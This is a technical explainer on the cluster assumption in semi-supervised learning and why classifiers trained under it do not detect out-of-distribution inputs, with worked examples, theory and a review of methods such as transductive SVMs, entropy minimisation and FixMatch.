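# The cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning and why classifiers cannot tell when an input is out of distribution

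## Classifying an input and judging whether it belongs

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers build it by collecting example inputs, attaching the correct class (the label) to each, and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. Labels are expensive because a person has to supply them, so semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. With either method, a classifier in use sooner or later receives an input that belongs to none of its classes. Detecting such inputs is a separate problem, known as anomaly detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it is not obvious how much a good classifier helps with it.

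In his lectures *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) describes his work on BugID, a project that assessed the health of streams by netting insects, photographing them and classifying each specimen. The system covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency and was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and nets also bring up small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for new classes at 20%, meaning that at the setting where the two error rates are equal, the system would accept a fifth of the unfamiliar specimens as familiar and reject a fifth of the familiar ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone dealt with the new classes.

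### Three tasks

In supervised classification, each training example pairs an input x with its class y, one of K known classes. Training produces a rule that maps any new input to one of those K classes, usually with a probability for each. Semi-supervised classification produces the same kind of rule, but from a small set of labelled pairs and a much larger set of unlabelled inputs. For the stream project, these might be a few hundred specimens that an entomologist has identified and many thousands of photographs that nobody has looked at. Most work on either task assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

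An anomaly detector is given a collection of normal inputs, generally without labels, and must determine whether a new input is normal, meaning only "of the expected kind". It does not have to name a class, and it treats the normal data as a single group even if they contain several classes. OOD detection with neural networks usually combines this task with classification. The training data have class labels, and the system must classify inputs from the known classes and reject the rest.

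The two names also have slightly different definitions. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an input that lies in a low-probability region of the distribution of normal data. An OOD input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an input can fit one definition but not the other. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a rare breed is improbable but still a cat, while a dog comes from a different distribution. An input can also be out of distribution without looking improbable, as when a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees produces readings that each look ordinary. In practice, the methods for finding improbable points are much the same under either name, and the distinction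 matters mainly when someone claims that a method detects "OOD inputs" in general.

### Density, and an example on a line

The input density, p(x), measures how likely inputs near x are under the training distribution, whatever their class. It is not itself a probability, but multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval around x gives roughly the probability that an input falls in that interval. The support is the set of inputs where the density is above zero. The class probabilities, p(y|x), are the probabilities of each known class given the input x, so they can be used to compare classes at a single input, while the density is used to compare inputs.

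An example small enough to work by hand helps to keep them apart. Let every input be a single number, and let there be two equally common classes. Values from the first class follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around −2, values from the second a normal distribution around +2, both with standard deviation 1. The input density is the average of the two curves:

p(x) = ½ · N(x; −2, 1) + ½ · N(x; +2, 1), where N(x; μ, 1) = exp(−(x − μ)²/2) / √(2π)

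The density is about 0.20 at x = 2, the centre of the second class. It is 0.054 at x = 0, halfway between the classes, and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at x = 10.

All three points lie in the support, because a bell curve never reaches zero. Being in the support is therefore too weak a test of whether an input belongs. Ruff and colleagues make the same observation about a single standard normal distribution, whose support is the entire line although about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. They formally define anomalies as the inputs with p(x) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall there.

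Most detectors compute an anomaly score, a number that is higher for inputs that seem more anomalous, and leave the user to choose the threshold. If the density p(x) were known, −log p(x) would be a natural score. Information theorists call it the surprisal, and it ranks inputs in the reverse order of their density. Nobody knows the density for photographs, and Dietterich notes that the data needed for a standard estimate of it grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is one reason researchers are interested in scores built from numbers that a classifier already computes.

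### From an input to class probabilities

A neural network classifier works in stages. Its layers first turn the input into a vector z, often a few hundred numbers long. These are the hidden features, the activations in an inner layer, usually the last one before the output. For each class k the network also holds a vector of weights w_k, and the product w_k · z gives that class's logit, an unnormalised score that may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K into probabilities:

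p(y = k | x) = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to one over the known classes, and an ordinary classifier has no entry for "none of these".

Training adjusts all the network's weights, including those that produce z, to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled examples. For one example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the case above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

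An anomaly score can use the output of any of these stages. A simple score is one minus the largest class probability. Another is the distance between an input's hidden features and those of the training data. Li and colleagues divide the common methods into those that use the logits (or the probabilities computed from them) and those that use the features.

### New classes and changed appearances

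A classifier for photographs of cats and dogs can encounter two kinds of shift. A picture of an airplane is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class, so neither label is correct. A cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift, since the appearance has changed but "cat" is still right. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the class probabilities given the input unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, so a cartoon airplane would be shifted along both.

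Whether a detector should flag the cartoon cat depends on the use. Most research on OOD detection is about new classes, and researchers in that area count refusing to classify the cartoon as a failure because the classifier should be able to handle it. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk settings such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only for inputs that closely match its training data.

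Researchers create test cases for semantic shift in two ways. They can hold back some classes of one dataset, for instance by training on the digits 1 to 5 of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and testing on all ten. This version of the problem is called open-set recognition. Or they can train on a whole dataset and mix in another at test time, such as Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Dietterich thinks the second kind is usually easier, because two datasets differ in overall image statistics as well as in content. He also thinks it seldom resembles real use, since a system that reads postcodes is unlikely to start receiving pictures of clothes.

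Difficulty varies within the second kind too. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark covering more than 30 methods, separates near-OOD from far-OOD tests. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near tests use other everyday photographs and the far tests use digits, clothing, textures and scenes. Before using Tiny ImageNet as a near test, the team removed 1,207 images that showed CIFAR-10 classes.

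### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector spots anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that if anomalies are rare, a detector that never raises an alarm is nearly always right. For example, on a test with 20 normal inputs and 5 anomalies, a detector that approves everything scores 80%.

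Better measures are based on how the anomaly score ranks the inputs. Suppose a detector ranks these 25 inputs as follows, starting with the most anomalous.

| Anomaly | Normal inputs with a higher score | Normal inputs with a lower score | Precision on reaching this anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1 | 19 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3rd | 1 | 19 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4th | 4 | 16 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
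| 5th | 14 | 6 | 5/19 = 0.26 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. Pairing each of the 5 anomalies with each of the 20 normal inputs gives 100 pairs. The anomaly has the higher score in 20 + 19 + 19 + 16 + 6 = 80 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

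FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) measures performance at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of the normal inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. Here the detector accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs and rejects only the highest-scoring one. It also rejects the first three OOD inputs and accepts the other two, so FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%.

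Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. Average precision is the mean of the last column, here 0.64, and is a common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Its chance level is roughly the share of anomalies in the test, here 0.2, rather than 0.5. Average precision therefore depends on how rare anomalies are, unlike AUROC and FPR@95. If every normal input is replaced by ten with almost the same score, AUROC stays at 0.80 and FPR@95 at 40%, but average precision falls to 0.30 because there are many more false alarms for each genuine one. Average precision may therefore matter most to a bank or hospital that has to check every alarm.

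Published numbers need care because papers differ in which inputs they call "positive". This choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but it changes the other two metrics. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reverses the roles in FPR@95, defining it as the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In the example, the detector must then catch all five anomalies, which produces 14 false alarms among 20 normal inputs, or 70% instead of 40%. A paper's choice of positive class doesn't reliably show which definition it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but still sets the threshold so that 95% of the normal inputs are accepted.

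### Semi-supervised models and unfamiliar inputs

The phrase "semi-supervised anomaly detection" is used for two settings. In one, the only labelled examples are normal, sometimes with unlabelled data alongside. In the other, a few labelled anomalies are also available. For example, a factory might have thousands of unlabelled sensor records and a dozen from machines that later broke down. Ruff and colleagues call it "confusing terminology" to use the name for training on normal examples alone, because for modelling purposes that setting is practically the same as having unlabelled data and assuming that most of it is normal. They use the name only for the second setting. The difference matters a lot when comparing results, because a detector trained on examples of anomalies starts with an advantage.

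In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) compared their own detector with a classifier that treats the second setting as ordinary semi-supervised classification with two classes, "normal" and "anomalous". The classifier did badly. In an appendix, they argue that this is because deep semi-supervised models designed for classification "have no notion of out-of-distribution". They connect this with the cluster assumption, the premise that points in the same cluster are likely to have the same class, which need not hold for anomalies because they need not resemble one another.

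The remark is brief and has no proof. Taken literally, it applies to a whole family of models, not just the one that failed in the test. The question is whether it is true of classifiers in general and, if so, what a model would need besides class labels to tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar one.

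## The cluster assumption and low-density separation

Unlabelled data give information about the input density p(x), which describes where inputs are common and where they are rare. A classifier needs the class probabilities p(y|x), which can in principle vary independently of p(x). Semi-supervised learning therefore needs an assumption that links p(x) to p(y|x), and the cluster assumption is a common choice.

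Seeger (2000), in *Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, explained why there has to be a link. Suppose one set of parameters, μ, describes how inputs are distributed and another, θ, describes how classes depend on inputs. Suppose also that a statistician considers μ and θ unrelated before seeing any data. Write X_l and Y_l for the labelled inputs and their classes, and X_u for the unlabelled inputs. The probability of all the data is then a product:

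P(X_l, Y_l, X_u | θ, μ) = P(Y_l | X_l, θ) · P(X_l, X_u | μ)

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the factor that contains μ. By Bayes' rule, the statistician's conclusions about θ therefore depend only on the labelled examples, no matter how many unlabelled photographs are added.

### The assumption in words and in symbols

Seeger proposed that two inputs should have the same label if some path joins them without leaving regions of relatively high density. For example, small changes can turn one person's handwritten 3 into another's while every shape along the way remains a common way to write a 3, but a path from a 3 to a 7 has to pass through shapes that hardly anyone writes.

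The idea soon became central to the field. In *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005), Chapelle and Zien called it "key to successful semi-supervised learning" and designed algorithms around it. The textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), which they edited with Bernhard Schölkopf, covers it and the related assumptions described below.

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, found Seeger's wording too loose for a proof. The same input can occur with different labels, so it is unclear what it means for two points to "have the same label", and "relatively high" density needs a threshold. Rigollet's version is for two classes, 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability of class 1 given x. The best possible classifier chooses class 1 wherever η(x) is at least ½. For a chosen density λ > 0, the level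 set is

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

The connected pieces of this set, T₁, T₂, and so on, are the clusters. The cluster assumption at level λ is that the best classifier assigns the same class to every point in a cluster. Individual labels within a cluster may still differ, as long as the same class is more likely at every point.

In the two-class example from the previous section, the classes follow bell curves around −2 and +2, and the likelier class changes at x = 0. With λ = 0.1, the level set consists of two intervals, from about −3.2 to −0.8 and from 0.8 to 3.2. The same class is likelier throughout each interval, so the assumption holds. With λ = 0.05, the assumption fails because the density at 0 is 0.054, which exceeds λ, so the two intervals merge into one that contains the point where the likelier class changes.

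Lowering λ therefore makes the assumption stricter. Rigollet lets users choose λ according to how much they trust the assumption. A cautious user can set λ high, but the assumption then covers fewer inputs. At λ = 0.1, the two intervals contain 77% of inputs, and the assumption does not constrain the other 23%.

### Smoothness and manifolds

Under the more general smoothness assumption, inputs that are close together probably share a class. In *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2022) note that this depends on what "close" means. Straight-line distance is one option, but it can be a poor measure for images, because shifting a digit by a few pixels changes many pixel values. If "close" means "in the same cluster", the smoothness assumption becomes the cluster assumption.

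There are also definitions in between. One method in the survey measures the distance between two inputs along the best path between them, and counts each step as shorter where data are dense:

D(x₁, x₂) = minimum over paths of ∫ exp(−α · p(x)) ds

With α = 0 this is the ordinary distance. With α = 10 in the two-class example, the distance from 1 to 3, inside a cluster, is 0.37, while the distance from −1 to 1, across the gap, is 0.93. Both pairs are 2 apart on an ordinary ruler. A rule that varies smoothly with D can change quickly in the gap but only slowly inside a cluster. (The method itself uses a smoothed version of the density.)

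A manifold is a curved surface that may have fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a coiled line drawn on a sheet of paper. Mey and Loog point out that researchers use "manifold assumption" in two ways. In one, it means that inputs close to each other along the manifold have similar class probabilities. Two points on neighbouring turns of the coil may belong to different classes, even though they are close together on the paper. This is essentially the cluster assumption, with distance measured along the manifold.

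The other meaning is only that the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold. This does not restrict how classes are arranged on the manifold, so it provides no link between p(x) and p(y|x). The survey describes a result for regression (predicting a number instead of a class) in which knowing the manifold gives no advantage in the worst case, because an algorithm that uses only labelled data can adapt to the manifold's dimension and improve at the same rate as one that is given the manifold.

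### Why boundaries fall in sparse regions

Low-density separation requires boundaries between classes to lie where data are sparse. It follows from the cluster assumption when the density p is continuous. If b is a point on a boundary, every ball around b contains inputs whose likelier classes differ. If p(b) were greater than λ, p would also exceed λ throughout some small ball around b. That ball would lie inside a single piece of the level set, where the cluster assumption requires all inputs to have the same likelier class. This is a contradiction, so p(b) is at most λ. The boundary at 0 in the example meets this condition for λ = 0.1.

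Conversely, if no boundary enters the level set, the likelier class cannot change within a piece. This is why *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) treats the two assumptions as equivalent.

Algorithms often use a stronger version and look for the boundary with the lowest density. In the example, 0 is both the best boundary and the sparsest point between the two centres because the two curves are symmetric. Ben-David and others have constructed examples, described below, in which the best boundary and the lowest-density boundary differ.

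### When unlabelled data help

In papers from 1995 and 1996, Castelli and Cover worked out how much a label helps once the clusters are known. They treated the inputs as a mixture of one distribution per class, and assumed that enough unlabelled data would reveal each distribution exactly. Labels are then needed only to learn which distribution belongs to which class.

Very few labels are needed for this. In the two-class example, unlabelled data would reveal two bell curves but not their names. A single labelled example settles the names correctly unless it happens to fall on the wrong side of 0, which has a probability of 2.3%. With two labelled examples, the chance of naming the curves the wrong way round is 0.23%, and with three it is 0.03%. For the general case, Mey and Loog give the error in excess of the best classifier's as roughly

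exp(n · ln(2√(q(1 − q)) · ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx))

where n is the number of labelled examples, q is the share of the first class, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two classes. For the example this comes to exp(−2n), so each further label divides the excess by about seven.

Castelli and Cover's premise is strong, since it requires knowing the exact distribution of each class. Rigollet needs only the clusters. If the density is known, the method is to let the labelled examples in each cluster vote, and to give the whole cluster the majority's class. Define

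δ_j = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| p(x) dx, taken over cluster T_j

This number is large if the cluster contains a large share of the inputs and its labels are consistent. Rigollet proves that the excess error inside the clusters is at most

2 Σ_j δ_j exp(−n δ_j² / 2)

In the example with λ = 0.1, δ is 0.38 for both clusters. The bound is 4% with 50 labelled examples and 0.1% with 100, and it falls by a factor of ten with roughly every 32 additional labels. Without unlabelled data, the excess error typically shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, so reducing it tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as many labels.

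The bound leaves out errors on inputs outside the clusters. Unlabelled data don't help there, and Rigollet shows that if such inputs have nonzero probability, the total excess error cannot fall faster than in ordinary supervised learning. The clusters also have to be estimated in practice, which adds an error that shrinks only as a power of the number of unlabelled inputs. Mey and Loog conclude that to keep the exponential rate, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow exponentially with the number of labelled ones.

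A further condition is that the labelled examples should not already reveal the clusters. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, analysed this in terms of the gap between two clusters and the typical spacing between data points. In d dimensions, n points spread over a unit cube are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. For instance, 100 labelled points in a unit square are about 0.1 apart, and 10,000 unlabelled points about 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, there are three cases:

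| Gap between clusters | Do labelled points reveal it? | Do unlabelled points reveal it? | Do unlabelled data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001 | No | No | No |

For any fixed gap, collecting more labels eventually makes the unlabelled data redundant. Singh and colleagues argue that this is why earlier theory, which mostly studied the limit of infinite data, reached conflicting conclusions about the value of unlabelled data. They also found an exception in regression, where unlabelled data can improve the convergence rate itself if the clusters overlap enough, because the density jumps at the edges of the overlap and a large unlabelled sample shows where those edges are.

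### Where the assumption fails

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, give a counterexample that differs from the two-class example only in the distance between the curves. The classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 around 0 and 2, so their centres are 2 apart instead of 4. The best boundary is halfway between them, at x = 1, but the curves now overlap so much that their sum has its only peak there too. Every level set is a single interval around that peak, so no useful choice of λ makes the cluster assumption hold, and an algorithm that avoids dense regions would miss the best boundary.

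Another example from Ben-David and colleagues has two visible clusters. One class follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other follows a wider curve around 4 with standard deviation 2. The best boundary is at about 1.7, but the sparsest point between the clusters is at about 2.4, because the wider curve extends towards the narrow one. The paper reports errors of 0.17 for the best boundary and 0.21 for the sparsest point, which match the sum of the two classes' error rates. If the classes are equally common, the chance of misclassifying a random input is half as large, about 8.5% and 10.8%. By either measure, placing the boundary at the sparsest point raises the error by about a quarter, and more unlabelled data would only locate that point more precisely.

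They present this as a case where the cluster assumption, loosely stated, is true because each class forms one hump. Rigollet's version is false here, though. The density at the best boundary is 0.101, slightly higher than the 0.100 at the peak of the wider curve, so any λ low enough for both clusters to appear puts the boundary inside one of them. The example is a good reason to be careful with the informal version, since "each class forms a cluster" and "each cluster has one likelier class" are different claims.

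Finding the sparsest boundary is also hard. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008) prove in *Learning Low-Density Separators* that some algorithms converge on it as the sample grows, but that none can guarantee a given accuracy from a fixed number of inputs for every distribution, even when the inputs lie on a line.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved a limit on how much unlabelled data can help without any assumption about labels. For simple families of classifiers on a line, even perfect knowledge of a smooth p(x) reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that the same holds for every family of classifiers, with a constant that depends on the family.

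In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) showed that the conjecture that knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor is false in general. Mey and Loog explain that the counterexample uses an infinitely flexible family of classifiers, for which an algorithm that knows p(x) needs only a limited number of labels, while no number is enough for an algorithm that doesn't. For families of limited flexibility, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi proved a slightly weaker form of the conjecture for problems where some classifier in the family makes no errors. The constant can still be very large, so the benefit is not necessarily small.

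Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, obtained a related result for noisy labels. According to Mey and Loog, the intuition is that if every labelling is possible, the labels seen so far carry no information about regions without labelled examples. Göpfert and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which p(x) determines the best classifier, so an algorithm that knows p(x) needs no labels.

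Even Rigollet's assumption guarantees less in the worst case than the exponential bound suggests. Ben-David, Lu and Pál calculate that with k clusters in d dimensions, an algorithm using only labelled data needs at most about d times as many labels as one that also knows p(x). The two results are compatible because the worst case includes clusters whose labels are split almost evenly between the two classes. If δ is 1/√n, the exponential factor in Rigollet's bound stays at exp(−½), about 0.61, however many labels there are. A factor of d can still be substantial, since a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

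Unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the cluster assumption is false, so a user would ideally check the assumption before relying on it. Checking it takes labelled data, however, because the assumption is about labels. Mey and Loog conjecture that a test would need as many labels as training a good classifier without the unlabelled data, which would defeat the test's purpose.

### When inputs cause the labels

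Another objection concerns how data are generated. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) sets out an argument that Schölkopf and others made in 2012. Its premise is that nature's mechanisms are independent modules, meaning that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect.

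If a classifier predicts a disease from risk factors such as age, diet and smoking, its inputs are causes of the label. By the premise, the distribution of risk factors in the population, p(x), carries no information about how they lead to disease, p(y|x). This is the situation in Seeger's derivation, where μ and θ are unrelated, so unlabelled records cannot improve the estimate of p(y|x). A cluster of 30-year-old smokers in the data may reflect who lives near the hospital rather than who falls ill.

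When the task is to predict the disease from its symptoms, the label now causes the inputs, so the independent modules are p(y), how common the disease is, and p(x|y), the symptoms it produces. The density p(x) is a mixture of the symptom patterns with and without the disease, so its clusters may well correspond to the label. The label also causes the input in the two-class example, where each class generates its own bell curve, and in handwriting, where the writer chooses a digit before drawing it.

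von Kügelgen and colleagues extend the argument to data that contain both causes and effects. They propose that clusters should be sought among the effects for given values of the causes, and construct an example to show why. Each class has its own straight-line relation between cause and effect, but the data as a whole divide into a left and a right group according to the cause. Standard semi-supervised methods separate left from right and get about half the labels wrong, no better than guessing. The class is visible only to someone who asks which of the two lines a point lies near.

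Supporters of the causal argument cite a review of earlier experiments, but the argument depends on an assumption about the world, that the modules are independent. It also applies only to estimating p(y|x). Mey and Loog note that a classifier's overall error is an average over p(x), so knowing p(x) can still help decide where a classifier of limited flexibility should be most accurate.

### Sparse regions away from any boundary

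Low-density separation requires data to be sparse wherever a boundary runs, but a region can also be sparse with no boundary nearby. In the two-class example, the density at x = 10 is about 20 trillion times lower than at x = 0, but the only boundary is at 0. Density also does not fall steadily as one approaches the boundary from far away. It is 0.1 at both x = 0.8 and x = 3.2, because the two points are about equally far from the centre of the cluster, although x = 3.2 is four times as far from the boundary.

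Pavlidis and colleagues designed an algorithm to find the flat boundary with the lowest density. Low density alone does not distinguish the gap between two classes from the empty space around them, so an unrestricted search can always find a lower density by moving further into the tail of the data, where every input is on the same side of the boundary. For clustering, they therefore restrict the search to boundaries within a set number of standard deviations of the data's mean.

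The assumption also doesn't determine how to label an input outside every cluster. Rigollet's classifier assigns such inputs to class 0 by convention, but any other label would satisfy the assumption equally well. Rigollet suggests using a "reject" label instead, meaning that the input should be classified from labelled data alone, or not at all if labels are too scarce.

This reject option picks out low-density inputs, as an anomaly detector does, but it doesn't separate strange inputs from ambiguous ones. With λ = 0.1 in the example, it rejects x = 10 along with 23% of ordinary inputs. About half of these ordinary inputs lie between the two clusters, where the classes overlap, and the rest lie in the outer tails. The option also depends on the estimate of the level set, which a classifier need not retain once it has its boundaries. Treating low density as a sign of abnormality requires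 a different premise, the concentration assumption, under which normal data occupy a small, dense part of the input space.

Inputs inside a cluster can also be a problem if the cluster contains no labelled examples. The assumption still implies that one of the two known classes is more likely throughout the cluster, because η(x) is the probability of class 1 as opposed to class 0 and has no value for "neither". Rigollet's majority vote has no labels to count in such a cluster, and the rule as written returns class 0.

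## How semi-supervised methods use the assumption, and what they do with unknown classes

Most semi-supervised methods add a term to the training loss that is large when unlabelled inputs lie near a class boundary, so reducing the loss moves the boundary towards sparse regions. Few find these regions by estimating the input density. The four methods below move the boundary in different ways, but in each, the loss on an unlabelled input depends only on the classifier's outputs for it, not on whether the input belongs to a known class.

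### Transductive support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) for two classes computes an output o = w · x + b for each input and chooses the class by the sign of o, so the boundary lies where o = 0. The margin is the strip around the boundary where o is between −1 and 1, and smaller weights w make it wider. Ordinary training looks for a wide margin with few labelled examples inside it or on the wrong side. The transductive SVM also tries to keep unlabelled inputs out of the margin. In *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008) write its loss as

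½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i o_i)² + C* Σ max(0, 1 − |o_j|)²

The first sum runs over the labelled examples, whose classes y_i are +1 or −1, and the second over the unlabelled inputs. C and C* are the weights of the two sums.

An unlabelled input adds 1 to the second sum if it lies on the boundary, 0.25 if its output o is 0.5 or −0.5, and nothing once |o| reaches 1. The loss is therefore higher when the boundary passes through a cluster than when it passes through a gap. Inputs far from the boundary add nothing, whether in the middle of a class or far from all other data.

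Minimising this loss is difficult because an unlabelled input on the boundary can move to either side, and each choice may lead to a different final boundary. Joachims published a practical algorithm in 1999. As Chapelle and colleagues describe it, it trains an ordinary SVM on the labelled examples and uses it to give every unlabelled input a provisional class. It then repeatedly swaps the classes of one positive and one negative input when this lowers the loss, and retrains the SVM. C* starts at a hundred-thousandth of its final value and rises gradually, so the labelled examples dominate at first.

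The swaps keep the share of positive inputs fixed, usually at the share among the labelled examples. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Large Scale Transductive SVMs*, explain that without such a constraint, the SVM can often get a very large margin by putting all the unlabelled inputs in one class. Pavlidis and colleagues met the same problem in clustering. If 60% of the labelled examples are positive, the algorithm labels 60% of the unlabelled inputs positive, even if some or all of them belong to neither class.

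The results vary between datasets. Collobert and colleagues report that Joachims's algorithm reduced the error from 18.9% to 7.4% on a set of newsgroup messages with 50 labels, but raised it from 23.2% to 26.5% on handwritten digits. They chose the settings that gave each method its lowest test error, so all these figures are optimistic. Part of the trouble is that the algorithm can miss the boundary with the lowest loss. On a small dataset of two interlocking crescents, Chapelle and colleagues found that this boundary made no errors, while Joachims's algorithm stopped at one with an error of 69%.

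### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation applies a similar idea to classifiers that output probabilities. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, in units called nats. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and highest if every class is equally likely. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed to minimise

−Σ ln p(y_i|x_i) + λ Σ H(p(y|x_j))

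where the first sum is the cross-entropy over the labelled examples, the second is the entropy over the unlabelled inputs, and λ sets the weight of the second.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives an unlabelled photograph the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.67 nats. A training step that changes the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. The reduction is the same whether the photograph shows a cat, a dog or an airplane, because entropy depends only on the two probabilities.

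The entropy term affects where the boundary goes because predictions are least certain near it. In the two-class example from the previous sections, with bell curves around −2 and +2, suppose the classifier gives the right-hand class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−4(x − b))), where b is the position of the boundary. For b = 0 this is the true class probability, and the average entropy over all inputs is about 0.06 nats. Moving the boundary to b = 1, on the slope of the right-hand cluster, raises the average to about 0.10 because more inputs now lie where the classifier is uncertain.

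But increasing the weight is an easier way to lower the entropy. If the 4 in the formula becomes 40 and the boundary stays at b = 1, the average entropy falls to about 0.01. The classifier is then nearly certain about almost every input, although the boundary is still in the wrong place. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore combine the entropy term with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the predicted probabilities from changing so abruptly at the boundary. Moving the boundary to a sparse region then becomes the easier way to lower the entropy.

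A neural network can lower its entropy in the same way, without moving its boundary away from the data. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained a small network with an entropy term on two crescents of points. After 1,000 steps the network was extremely confident at every point, but its boundary cut through the unlabelled data. They explain that a flexible network can wind its boundary around individual points and then increase its logits.

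Grandvalet and Bengio tested their method on two clusters in 50 dimensions. Its error averaged 14.1% over 75 settings, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without unlabelled data and 10.4% for one that had every label. They then replaced 2% of the inputs with outliers from a much wider distribution. With 50 labelled examples, the method's error still fell from 8.5% to 6.6% as the number of unlabelled inputs rose from 50 to 1,500. A mixture model, which estimates the density of each class, did worse than a classifier that ignored the unlabelled data.

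The likely reason is that most of these outliers lie far from the boundary, where predictions are already confident and the entropy term has almost no effect. This is useful for classification, but it also means training does not teach the classifier to treat those outliers differently from ordinary inputs.

In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters, so the cluster assumption was false. Entropy minimisation did no harm, because Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by checking predictions on held-out labelled examples, which gave a value close to zero. The labels prevented harm, which fits Mey and Loog's view that testing the assumption requires labelled data.

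### Pseudo-labels and consistency

A pseudo-label is a class that the classifier assigns to an unlabelled input and then trains on as if it were a real label. FixMatch (Sohn, Berthelot et al., 2020) combines pseudo-labels with consistency regularisation, which trains the classifier to keep its prediction the same when an image changes in ways that preserve its class.

For each unlabelled image u, FixMatch makes two altered copies. The weak copy is flipped or shifted slightly. The strong copy is heavily distorted by random image transformations, and has a patch blanked out. If the largest class probability for the weak copy is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ, and the loss for the image is

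−ln p(ŷ | strong copy of u)

FixMatch skips an image if the network's highest class probability for the weak copy is below a set threshold, so the image adds nothing to the loss at that step. For example, if the network gives the weak copy a probability of 0.97 for "cat" and the strong copy only 0.60, the loss is 0.51, and training raises the strong copy's probability. If the weak copy had received 0.80, FixMatch would have skipped the image.

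The loss is high where a boundary separates images from their distorted copies, which happens more often when the boundary runs through a dense region than through a gap. Copies of similar images also resemble one another, so a label can spread from image to image through a cluster, along paths like those Seeger describes through regions of high density. Sohn and colleagues note that pseudo-labelling is also closely related to entropy minimisation, because the target is always a fully confident prediction.

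Combining pseudo-labels with consistency works far better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured an error of 5.1% for FixMatch, 49.8% for pseudo-labels alone and 54.3% for an early method based on consistency alone. With four labels per class, FixMatch had an error of 11.4%. Much of this performance depends on the choice of distortions. For example, a developer who includes horizontal flips adds the knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat, which is not in the unlabelled data.

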